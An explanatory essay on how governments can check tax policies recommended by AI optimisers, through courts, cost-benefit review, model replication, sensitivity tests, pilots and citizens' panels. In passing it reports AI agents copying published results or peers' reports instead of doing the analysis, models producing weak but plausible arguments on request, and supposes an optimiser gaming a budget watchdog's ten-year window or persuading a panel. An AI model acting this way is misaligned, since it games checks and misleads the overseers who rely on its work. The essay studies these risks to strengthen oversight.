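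Agencies must consider comments, but they don't have to obey them. If every driver in Braess's example objected to closing the shortcut, an agency could show them the arithmetic and close it anyway. An agency can therefore adopt a recommendation that is right but unpopular. The weakness of the comment process is that few people read most proposals. Of the ten proposed tax regulations that GAO picked at random for *Tax Regulations* (2026), one had received 11,050 comments, but four had received five or fewer.

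Anyone whom the final rule harms can ask a court to strike it down as "arbitrary and capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. In 1981 the federal traffic safety agency cancelled a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts because carmakers planned to meet it with belts that drivers could detach. Insurers sued, and in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) the Supreme Court explained how to apply the standard and ruled against the agency, partly because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. A computer search would have the same defect if officials left an obvious alternative off its list of options.

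Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, quotes the four grounds that the court gave for finding a rule arbitrary. They match four of the sources of surprise fairly well:

| The agency... | Source of surprise | How it might arise in a computed tax rule |
|---|---|---|
| relied on factors that Congress did not intend | The adviser serves another aim | Officials tuned the program to favour swing states |
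| ignored an important aspect of the problem | The objective omits something | Nobody counted the cost of replacing unpaid care |
| gave reasons that contradict the evidence | The model is wrong | The model assumes no avoidance, but audits show plenty |
| gave reasons too implausible to reflect expertise | The search exploited an error | The best design has nine thousand tiny taxes |

A court can apply these grounds only to faults that someone discovers and argues in a lawsuit. If an agency's explanation is plausible and nobody spots the bug behind it, the rule will survive.

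Judges have dealt with computer models for decades. In *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), a federal appeals court let the Environmental Protection Agency use models to set pollution limits for coal plants, provided it disclosed its assumptions and admitted uncertainty. The court also insisted that "ultimate responsibility for the policy decision remains with the agency rather than the computer". Ascher adds that an agency must fully defend any model it uses to inform a rule. An official whose only defence was that the search had ranked a policy first would probably lose in court.

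It is less clear whether an official may lawfully approve an AI-written rule without thinking about it. Ascher considers it reasonable to argue that rubber-stamping is unlawful in itself, but no court has tested this argument. In a later essay, *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026), he proposes that agencies should not use a language model's output if checking it would take as much work as doing the analysis themselves. For example, a lawyer can check whether a rule fits one court decision, but can hardly check whether it fits every relevant one.

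Some optimisers can satisfy this principle more easily than language models can. An agency could check the multipliers in the subsidy example in a minute and then rely on the claim that no other split scores higher, though it would still have to defend the predicted benefits.

Court review is much weaker for income tax rates, because Congress sets them by statute and the arbitrary-and-capricious standard applies to agencies, not to Congress. A judge will generally uphold a tax law if it has any conceivable rational basis. If Congress enacted the AI Economist's schedule with the hump, a challenger could not overturn it by showing that the simulation had only four workers. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service do face the standard when they write regulations that fill in the details of a tax law.

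Even then, a rule that raises taxes is more likely to be challenged in court than one that cuts them. A taxpayer who owes more because of a regulation can usually sue, but one who objects to someone else's tax break usually can't. One person GAO interviewed worried that this encourages the Treasury to write rules that lose revenue. A cautious ministry might therefore block a machine's surprising tax increase but approve an equally dubious tax cut.

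### How cost-benefit review treats a tax

Before a major American regulation takes effect, the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews the agency's estimate of its costs and benefits. Agencies are supposed to compare the regulation with alternatives and with doing nothing. An optimiser should do this comparison well, because it has already compared many alternatives. The review could show that the optimiser's model omits an important cost, or that a modest policy achieves nearly as much as the strange one it recommended.

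Tax regulations were largely exempt from this review between 1983 and 2017, became subject to it in 2018, and were exempt again from June 2023 until July 2025. GAO examined the economic analyses that Treasury officials said had best informed their choices, which covered four major tax regulations from 2020 and 2021. All four analyses compared alternatives, but only one gave specific estimates of costs and benefits, and only one estimated the effect on tax revenue.

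One of the four concerned a tax break for people who sell an asset and invest the gain in a poor area. If someone gained $1 million on one property and lost $300,000 on another, the proposed regulation would have let her postpone tax on $700,000, while the final one let her postpone it on the full $1 million. The Treasury analysed neither the lost revenue nor whether poor areas would get more investment. Treasury officials told GAO that they generally lack the data and models for such estimates. If so, they would also struggle to judge a machine's estimates.

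Standard cost-benefit analysis treats a tax payment as a transfer. If a regulation took $300 million from carers and gave it to everyone else, the loss and the gain would cancel, and the analysis would show only the costs of administration and changed behaviour. Federal guidance recommends a separate description of who gains and who loses, which would show a reviewer that carers pay, but the method doesn't determine how much this should count against the policy. So cost-benefit review is much better at finding faulty predictions than unfair objectives.

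### Quality checks on government models

In 2012 a bad model undermined the award of a British railway contract. That August the Department for Transport chose FirstGroup to run trains on the west coast main line, and Virgin, which had lost, challenged the decision. To work out how much money each bidder should guarantee in case revenue fell short, officials had used a model that colleagues developed for another purpose. They also confused inflation-adjusted figures with cash amounts, so the guarantees came out far too small. The department cancelled the competition in October, and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee put the cost to taxpayers at £50 million or more.

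The government then asked Nicholas Macpherson, the Treasury's most senior official, to review its models. He found more than 500 that were critical to the government's work. In 2015 the Treasury published the Aqua Book, its guidance on analysis, under which analysts must verify a model (check that it does the calculation they intended) and validate it (check that it suits the decision). Someone outside the immediate team should confirm that the analysts have done enough of both, and important decisions need more checking than minor ones.

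These checks might well have caught the railway error, and they are the best existing defence against a wrong model or a bug in the score. But analysts usually test a model on policies that resemble past ones, and an optimiser may recommend a policy far outside that range. A tax model that predicts revenue well at top rates between 40 and 50 per cent has not been shown to do so at 90. An evaluator should validate the model again at the recommended policy, and look most closely at any effects it predicts only there.

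The Aqua Book also assumes that a minister or senior official knows what question the analysis should answer. An analyst can verify and validate a model that maximises equality times productivity without asking whether anyone wants that goal.

### What fiscal watchdogs can certify

Many countries have an independent body that checks what a budget will cost. Britain's is the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). In 2012 it had to judge the government's estimate that cutting the top rate of income tax from 50 to 45 per cent would cost only about £100 million, which many people found hard to believe. The cut would have cost about £3 billion a year if high earners had not changed their behaviour, but the government expected them to report more income at the lower rate. The OBR accepted the figure as a reasonable central estimate but stressed that it was very uncertain.

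The estimate depended on an elasticity of 0.45, which anyone could dispute. The evidence for it was messy because high earners had anticipated the 50 per cent rate and moved an estimated £16 to £18 billion of income into the year before it began. The simulated workers in the AI Economist also learned to time their income to reduce their tax.

A fiscal watchdog such as the OBR can catch a wrong forecast, and its independence makes it useful when ministers may have ordered the answer they wanted. But the law forbids the OBR to consider the effects of alternative policies. It could report that the carers' surcharge would raise the predicted sum, but it could not report that a land tax would raise as much with less harm.

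A watchdog also can't help if politicians ignore it. In September 2022 the British government announced large tax cuts without a forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). Investors sold government bonds, and the government soon abandoned most of the cuts. A law passed in 2024 lets the OBR assess major measures even if the government doesn't ask it to.

An optimiser can also learn to exploit the watchdog's method. In the United States, official estimates of a bill's effect on the budget usually cover ten years. Suppose a worker saves $1,000 for retirement, her savings quadruple in 30 years, and the tax rate is 25 per cent. The government can take $250 now or $1,000 when she retires. She ends up with $3,000 either way, and the two payments are worth the same to a government that discounts future money at the rate her savings grow. But a ten-year estimate counts the $250 and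 leaves out the $1,000.

A computer search for the policy with the best official ten-year budget estimate would soon produce a proposal to tax all retirement saving up front instead of at withdrawal. Congress did this on a smaller scale in 2022, when it required some higher-paid older workers to pay tax up front on part of their retirement saving. This made the law look cheaper over the ten years the estimate covered. A 30-year estimate would expose this trick, but longer forecasts are less certain.

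### AI rules written for decisions about individuals

Canada and the European Union have rules specifically for AI, but they wrote them mainly for uses other than designing taxes.

Canadian federal departments must complete an algorithmic impact assessment before they use an automated system to make, or help make, administrative decisions about people or businesses. The assessment has about a hundred questions, including whom a decision affects, how easily someone could reverse it and what data the system uses. The answers place the system at one of four impact levels, and at the two highest a person must make the final decision. Departments must publish the results of their assessments.

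A program that decides which carers' tax returns to audit would need an assessment, but one that recommends a surcharge on all carers probably wouldn't, because a proposal for legislation is not a decision about a particular client. If a department filled in the questionnaire anyway, the questions about who is affected might reveal something missing from the objective, but they are less likely to reveal a bad motive, since the department answers them itself.

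The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems that decide who gets public benefits, screen job applicants or try to influence how people vote, but not tools that advise a ministry on what policy to adopt. A system that only recommends tax policy would therefore not ordinarily count as high-risk, although one that also decided who qualified for a benefit could.

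Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, check their data and make human oversight possible, and public bodies that use the systems will have to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The later date is for AI built into regulated products such as machinery, so the earlier one would apply to a benefits system.

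Regulating a program that assesses one carer's claim but not a program that sets every carer's tax may seem odd. The usual defence is that carers' representatives can argue against a tax in parliament, which has to approve it, while someone denied a benefit by an algorithm faces the state alone. This defence holds only if legislators know that a machine designed the tax and can find out what the machine was maximising. A government could largely meet these conditions by publishing the objective, model and data behind any computed proposal it sends to parliament.

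### When comments and reasons become cheap

Most of these reviews rely on written arguments, which AI can now produce at almost no cost. In August 2023, the Treasury and the IRS proposed a rule on reporting cryptocurrency and other digital-asset transactions. The proposal received 44,821 comments, and some commenters said they had used AI. IRS officials told GAO that AI words each comment differently even when thousands of people are making the same point, which makes duplicate-detection software less effective. The IRS cannot identify AI-written comments and has no policy for handling them. It must still consider every unique comment, including those written by AI.

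The large number of comments has not yet done much measurable damage to tax rules. Officials said they had enough staff and that the volume did not substantially change the timetable. The greater danger is that officials will miss a useful comment. Suppose 40 of the 44,821 comments each contained an important and distinct point. An official who read 1,000 at random would expect to see about one of the 40. An AI sorting tool that recognised 95 per cent of them would still miss two, and either could be the basis of a successful lawsuit. Ascher suggests testing such tools on comments from past regulations, where the agency has already identified the important points.

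Chris Schmitz, a researcher in Berlin, told Stokel-Walker that governments could let each citizen comment only once. The limit would help when officials use comments to measure public opinion, but it would help less with a technical rule, because one accountant may know of five loopholes that a thousand other commenters don't.

Broughel, an economist, thinks the bigger loss is that agencies can no longer learn anything about a sender from the comment. A detailed technical comment used to take time and legal fees, so it showed that the sender had something at stake and probably knew the subject. Now anyone can produce one. Broughel compares this to a used-car market where buyers can't tell good cars from bad, so they won't pay extra for good ones. If agencies start to discount all comments, people with real knowledge will stop writing them. Comment counts were already a poor guide before language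 models. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 plan to repeal internet rules were fake.

Agencies can use the same technology to defend whatever they have decided. Ascher warns that language models will often construct "weak but colorable arguments" when users ask for them, and that officials under pressure may nudge a model towards the conclusion they prefer without realising it. He recommends that reviewers of an AI-written analysis also see the prompts that produced it. A reviewer could also ask the same model to defend the policy the agency rejected. If that defence is just as convincing, the first one is not evidence for the agency's choice. The same problem arose for the students whose adviser argued for whatever answer the researchers had assigned.

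Nick Caputo, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, is more hopeful. He argued in an essay that advanced AI could help government agencies perceive, reason and remember better, and could make their decisions easier for outsiders to scrutinise. Broughel replied that this assumes "the reasoning an agency displays formally is the reasoning it actually used". AI alone does not change what officials want, so an agency may make decisions as before and publish better-looking reasons for them. In a note printed with the reply, Caputo described Broughel's worry as being that agencies will use AI to create "scrutability theater". He conceded that legal reforms are probably necessary, but added that Congress, the courts and the public could use AI to inspect agencies directly.

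Outside inspectors have begun using language models in a limited way. GAO used one to summarise what the public wanted from future tax regulations, then checked the themes against the government's own plan. An outsider with a similar tool could compare thousands of pages of official reasons and find contradictions that no person would have time to look for, but could not find a motive that the agency never recorded.

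An optimiser gives inspectors more to check than a language model's essay does, but an official can also use it to produce a rigorous-looking justification for a decision already made. Suppose a minister has already decided on a top tax rate of 40 per cent. Using Saez's formula with a value of 1.5 for the parameter *a*, an official can get that rate by setting the elasticity at 1 and giving top earners' extra dollars no weight, or by setting the elasticity at 0.25 and treating an extra dollar for a top earner as worth 75 cents of government revenue.

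Outsiders could challenge the elasticity of 1 by comparing it with published estimates. The 75 cents would be harder to challenge because it is a value judgement that some people sincerely hold. To learn whether the official held it before seeing the result, outsiders would need a dated record of every run, including those with results the minister did not want.

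## Independent tests, pilots and citizens' panels before adoption

Existing government reviews mostly examine what officials have written about a policy. A government that receives a strange recommendation can also gather new evidence by asking outsiders to rebuild the calculation, trying the policy on a small scale, or having a group of citizens study it, though each of these checks reveals only some faults.

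### Rebuilding the calculation

A second team that rebuilds a model from a written description, without the original code, is unlikely to repeat the first team's slips. One such slip affected an estimate for the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the US tax and spending law of 2025. The Tax Foundation, an American research group, estimated that the law would raise long-run GDP by 1.2 per cent. Watson, Li and colleagues later cut this to 0.7 per cent in *One Big Beautiful Bill Act Tax Policies*. The foundation's model had mishandled the price of housing services and so understated the law's effect on housing investment. The foundation found the mistake itself, but only after the law had passed.

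AI agents now make it much easier to rebuild a model from its description. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) gave agents the data and a description of the methods from 48 social-science papers, but no code or results. The three best agents matched the sign of the published estimates 85 to 91 per cent of the time. Most failures occurred because the papers had left out part of the method. So if nobody can rebuild a ministry's model, the ministry may have described it badly. In early versions of the experiment, the agents could see the results and often copied them.

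A team can also build its own model from scratch, which tests the assumptions as well as the code. In *CEA's Fantastical Economic Assumptions*, the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), which campaigns for lower deficits, collected eight estimates of how the 2025 law would affect American output in 2034. They ranged from a fall of 0.1 per cent to a rise of 2.6 per cent, although the teams modelled slightly different versions of the bill and a few used other dates. The highest estimate came from the president's economists, and the next highest was 1.1 per cent. According to CRFB's *OBBBA Would Cost More on a Dynamic Basis, Says CBO*, every model that counted the effect of extra debt on interest costs found that the law's economic effects would increase the deficit. Officials could therefore see from the comparison which assumption to argue about, but not who was right.

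Agreement among AI systems is weaker evidence than it looks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied 71 models that answered the same multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had guessed. The more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

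Suppose each of two systems misses a certain kind of bug one time in ten. If their misses are unrelated, both miss it one time in a hundred. If the second misses 60 per cent of the bugs that the first misses, both miss it six times in a hundred.

AI systems can also share a habit that comparing them with one another would not reveal. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 AI agents test the same six hypotheses on stock-market data. The agents disagreed on much else, but all of them fitted a trend line to the data. In an earlier study of human researchers, 58 per cent of the teams had used another approach. None of the agents tried it, though the wording of the agents' instructions may have discouraged it. Reviews by other AI agents did not bring the estimates closer together. When the agents saw the five top-rated reports, many simply copied them. On one question, 87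 per cent of the agents that had measured trading in dollars switched to counting shares, while 68 per cent of those that had counted shares switched to dollars.

A ministry should use models from several companies and at least one team of people, and withhold each one's work from the others until all have finished.

### Changing the assumptions and the objective

A recommendation may depend on one doubtful number even when the calculation is correct. To check for this, analysts list the defensible choices, rerun the calculation under many combinations of them, and count how often the recommended policy still ranks first. This is a sensitivity test, also called a multiverse analysis when researchers apply it to a published study.

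Economic findings often do badly on such tests. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) used AI agents to re-estimate the main claims of 324 finance papers. On average, 68 per cent of the defensible versions of an analysis found an effect in the published direction, but only 25 per cent found one that was also statistically significant. For 16 per cent of the claims, a single analytical choice decided the result. Some of this fragility may come from the agents, which reproduced only 42 per cent of the original estimates and sometimes had to use different data. But a tax model takes its elasticities from studies like these, so its builders should run it with the whole range of published values.

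The same test works on the objective. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, which simulated the American response to COVID-19, recommended about $35 billion in federal payments to citizens. Quadrupling the government's weight on health relative to the economy raised the recommendation to $4.4 trillion. More data on infections cannot show which weight is right. The developers also varied how strongly restrictions affect jobs and infections, and the computed policies beat the real ones in most cases but not in the most extreme. All these tests took place inside one simulator, so they could not reveal a fault in its basic design.

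If the recommendation changes with an elasticity, officials should try to measure that elasticity better, but if it changes with the weight on health, they need a political decision. The main danger is that a ministry that wants a particular answer will test only a narrow range of values, so someone outside the ministry should set the ranges before anyone runs the model.

### Writing predictions down first

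The designers of a policy can record what they expect to happen, by when and according to which statistics, and let someone else compare this with the outcome. A common penalty for a forecast with probability p is (p − x)², where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a machine gives a 90 per cent chance that a tax will raise at least £2 billion, and a fiscal watchdog gives 60 per cent. Their penalties are 0.01 and 0.16 respectively if the tax raises that much, and 0.81 and 0.36 if it doesn't. The forecaster with the lowest average penalty over many predictions deserves the most trust, and one who is often too confident will do badly.

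Scoring a policy well requires a prediction about the policy itself. A chart in the White House Council of Economic Advisers' *The Economic and Fiscal Benefits of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2026) shows that the American economy grew faster after the 2017 tax cuts than two official bodies had forecast. But the forecasts dated from December 2016 and January 2017, before the tax law existed, so the gap between forecast and actual growth includes the effect of everything else that changed. The comparison also came from a government that had just extended the same tax cuts.

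According to CRFB, the council also predicted that the 2025 law would make output 4.6 to 4.9 per cent higher in 2028 than it would be without the law, while other modellers expected 0.1 to 1.3 per cent. Even when the 2028 figures are published, nobody will know what output would have been without the law. To score such a prediction properly, a government needs a comparison group of people who did not get the policy.

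### What a trial of 3,000 people could show

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on a trial in which two American charities gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, and gave a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. Participants were assigned to the two groups at random. They were aged 21 to 40 and lived in and around Dallas and Chicago or elsewhere in Texas and Illinois.

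The share of recipients who were working or looking for work was 3.9 percentage points lower than in the $50 group. They worked one to two hours less a week, and their yearly income, excluding the payments, was about $1,800 lower. For each dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 29 cents. Recipients spent most of the time they gained on leisure, and the quality of their jobs did not improve.

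The researchers had published their analysis plan in advance, and over 95 per cent of participants answered the main surveys, which makes this unusually good evidence. Even so, the estimates changed between versions of the paper. An earlier version of *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* put the fall in participation at 2.0 points and the loss of income at $1,500. A ministry should wait for the final analysis before it announces that a pilot has passed.

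A small trial, however well run, also misses effects that would appear only in a national scheme. If 1,000 people scattered across two states work 5 per cent less, no employer notices. If everyone on a low income did so, employers might raise wages to attract them back, and landlords might raise rents because tenants had more money. The trial left out the taxes that would pay for a national scheme. Giving 50 million adults $12,000 a year would cost $600 billion a year, and raising that much in tax would change people's behaviour too.

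Some responses to a policy are slow. The effects on work grew over the trial's three years, and the trial couldn't show whether people who expect such payments for life would choose different careers. Recipients felt better in the first year, but a one-year pilot would have missed that this gain had disappeared by the second.

People may also behave differently because they know a trial will end. Vivalt and colleagues did their last main survey a few months before the payments stopped, to avoid measuring people's preparations for the end. But the participants knew the end date from the start, and some may have kept a job they would have left if the money had been permanent. In that case the trial understates the effect of a permanent income. A trial of a higher tax could overstate the tax's effect, because people can postpone a bonus until the trial is over.

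Participants in tax trials may also gain by hiding income, which makes the results less reliable. The US government ran four experiments between 1968 and 1980 to test a negative income tax, which pays people less as they earn more. Vivalt and colleagues note that participants systematically misreported their incomes. Payroll records would now catch some of this misreporting, but not income from cash work.

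### Stages and expiry dates

A government can measure some of a policy's effects on wages and rents by introducing it in whole towns, chosen at random, and comparing them with towns that get it later. This costs more than a trial of scattered individuals, and some people will move or shift their income across town boundaries.

Financial regulators already adopt rules in stages. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, has run pilots that changed the rules on short selling and on the size of price steps for some stocks but not others. Gao and Xiao re-examined 324 finance papers based on these and other experiments, and found that many of the conclusions depended on how researchers had analysed the data. So a government should publish its method of analysis before a staged policy begins, or each side will pick the method that favours it.

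An expiry date makes a policy end unless legislators vote to keep it. This puts the burden of proof on the policy's supporters, but only in theory. Much of the 2017 US tax law was due to expire after 2025. Watson and colleagues calculate that letting those parts lapse would have raised taxes for 62 per cent of taxpayers, and Congress made most of the expiring tax cuts permanent.

Expiry dates can also make a policy look cheap. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The House-Passed Reconciliation Bill* (2025) estimated that the bill's tax proposals would reduce revenue by $4.3 trillion with their expiry dates and $5.6 trillion if Congress made them permanent. A government that uses an expiry date as a safeguard should therefore publish the cost of renewal at the start and require an independent evaluation before the vote on renewal.

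### Asking a citizens' panel

None of these checks can determine whether a policy is fair, but a citizens' panel can show whether people think it is fair once they have had time to study it. Organisers choose members by lot, give them briefing papers that both sides have approved, let them question experts, and have them discuss the issue in small groups before they vote.

Organisers can use deliberative polling, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin devised, to find out whether the discussion itself changes people's views. They survey the panel members and similar people who don't attend, both before and after the event. Suppose support for a tax falls from 60 to 40 per cent among the members and stays at 60 per cent among the others. The news can't explain the difference, because both groups could follow it.

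Such a result would show that taking part changed people's minds, but not that their later views were better. Whoever writes the briefing papers can strongly influence the panel, and a persuasive AI system could be very good at this. The system that recommended a policy should therefore have no part in preparing the panel. A government could also hold two panels of 150 people with different organisers. If their votes differ by more than about 11 percentage points, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and the government should look at what the organisers did differently.

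As in a survey, the organisers should ask separately whether members believe the forecast and whether they would find the tax acceptable if the forecast were right.

### A tax hump from computer to parliament

Imagine a country that takes 35 per cent of all income in tax. A computer searches through schedules with three brackets, none of them with a rate above 50 per cent, and recommends taking 30 per cent of income up to £30,000, 50 per cent of income between £30,000 and £60,000, and 30 per cent of anything above that. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose there are only four kinds of worker:

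| Income | Workers | Tax now | Recommended tax | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | 10 million | £7,000 | £6,000 | −£1,000 |
| £45,000 | 4 million | £15,750 | £16,500 | +£750 |
| £80,000 | 6 million | £28,000 | £30,000 | +£2,000 |
| £200,000 | 1 million | £70,000 | £66,000 | −£4,000 |

If nobody changed what they earned, revenue would rise by £1 billion. The model predicts a rise of £7.9 billion, mainly because it also predicts that people earning above £60,000 will earn much more once they keep 70p of each extra pound instead of 65p. Its elasticity is 0.7 for them and 0.25 for everyone else.

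Many people would dislike this schedule. A nurse on £45,000 who takes an extra shift would keep half of the pay, while a lawyer on £200,000 would keep 70 per cent and get a tax cut as well. Before any testing starts, parliament agrees on what would stop the proposal:

| Check | Source of surprise | What stops the proposal | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another team rebuilds the model | The search exploited an error | The revenue estimates differ by over £1 billion and nobody can explain why | Fiscal watchdog |
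| Outsiders vary the assumptions | The model is wrong | The reform loses money at a plausible elasticity | Fiscal watchdog |
| Auditors read the dated record of every run | The adviser serves another aim | The ministry hid runs or changed the objective to get this result | Parliament's audit committee |
| Twenty towns try the schedule for three years | The model is wrong, or people are mistaken about effects | Middle incomes fall too far | Independent evaluator |
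| A citizens' panel studies the schedule | The objective omits something, or people would revise their values | Most members accept the forecast but call the schedule unfair | Parliament, after a public debate |

The second team gets the same £7.9 billion, so a coding error is unlikely. The audit finds nothing wrong either. But when outsiders set the elasticity for high earners to 0.25, the same as for other people, the gain shrinks to £0.9 billion.

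They also find that the search was too narrow because it was limited to three brackets. Adding a fourth that keeps the rate at 35 per cent above £120,000 would leave the tax on £200,000 at exactly £70,000, as it is now. With an elasticity of 0.25 for everyone, this version raises £3.7 billion. It keeps the hump and removes the tax cut for people on £200,000, which was one of the things people disliked most.

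Changing the objective shows how much the result depends on a value judgement. If a pound counts the same whoever has it, the new version does slightly more harm than good, because it discourages some middle earners from working. It becomes worthwhile if a pound for someone on £20,000 counts at least 13 per cent more than a pound for anyone else or for the government. Most people would probably accept that weighting, but the public should decide.

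The uncertainty is now about how much middle earners will respond, so the pilot concentrates on them. The model predicts that their incomes will fall by about 6 per cent. The reform would lose money if they fell by more than 10 per cent, and the evaluator publishes that limit before the pilot begins. Suppose they fall by 7 per cent. The reform would still raise £2.6 billion, so it passes. The evaluator also follows the towns for another year. If middle incomes jump as soon as the pilot ends, people had postponed some of their pay, and the true response is smaller than 7 per cent.

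The panel then hears the results and considers the nurse's case. If most members find the schedule acceptable, parliament can adopt it with an expiry date. If they believe the forecast and still object, the ministry adds a constraint that the marginal rate may never fall as income rises, runs the search again, and publishes how much the constraint worsens the forecast results. Parliament can then adopt either version or reject both.

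### The same checks on a tax for an inborn trait

Suppose the computer finds a gene variant associated with higher earnings. It recommends that the 6 million workers who carry it pay £1,000 more a year and the other 15 million pay £400 less.

This proposal would pass the technical checks more easily than the hump. A second team would get the same figures. As with the height tax, the elasticity hardly matters, because working less wouldn't lower anyone's bill. A pilot would probably raise almost exactly the predicted revenue.

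Some supporters of the hump would have dropped it if the pilot had shown middle incomes falling by 15 per cent, and some opponents would have accepted it if those incomes had hardly fallen. But a person who thinks the state must not tax people for their genes learns nothing relevant from a successful pilot. More accurate genetic data would make the tax more objectionable to that person, since the computer could then recommend a larger one.

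The decision therefore rests with the panel, parliament and, in many countries, the courts. The panel is less neutral than it seems, because in a random group of 150 people, about 107 would gain £400 a year from the tax and 43 would lose £1,000. The government could require separate majorities among carriers and non-carriers, but this would give the minority a veto, and few people would want the rich to have a veto over taxes on them. Someone has to decide which groups deserve that protection, and testing the forecast can't help with that decision.

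### When waiting costs more than a mistake

Critics can object that these checks protect whatever tax a country already has, since the flat rate of 35 per cent was never required to go through a pilot or a citizens' panel. As with the reversal test, the fair response is to put the existing policy through the same tests where possible and see which policy does better. It would also be a mistake to demand that a reform survive every variation, because, as Gao and Xiao point out, even a true effect can lose statistical significance under some defensible analyses.

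Most of the delay comes from pilots, and some of the other checks take very little time. Gao and Xiao ran a full sensitivity analysis of ten published papers for a median of $56 and about three hours of computing per paper. Checking a national tax model would take longer, but weeks rather than years.

Whether a pilot is worth the delay depends on how bad a mistake could be. Suppose a reform has a 70 per cent chance of being good, which would make it worth £4 billion a year, and a 30 per cent chance of being bad. Suppose also that a three-year pilot would detect 80 per cent of bad reforms. Waiting three years costs an expected £8.4 billion (0.7 × £12 billion), and the pilot has a 24 per cent chance (0.3 × 0.8) of preventing a bad reform. The pilot is therefore worthwhile only if a bad reform would do more than £35 billion of damage (£8.4 billion ÷ 0.24).

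Pilots also reject some good reforms by chance. If this happens to one in ten, and a good reform would have lasted 20 years, the average cost of the pilot rises to about £13.2 billion, and the damage it prevents would have to exceed £55 billion.

If a mistaken tax reform would cost £4 billion and parliament could repeal it after a year, the government should skip the pilot, adopt the reform with an expiry date and watch the results. If the mistake would instead drive companies away permanently, at a total cost of £60 billion, the government should wait for the pilot. In an epidemic, three years of testing would be far too long, and even a three-week delay might cause more deaths than a mistaken rule that officials could withdraw within days.

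To collect the gene tax, the government would need a record of every worker's DNA. If somebody copied those records, repealing the tax would not get the copies back.
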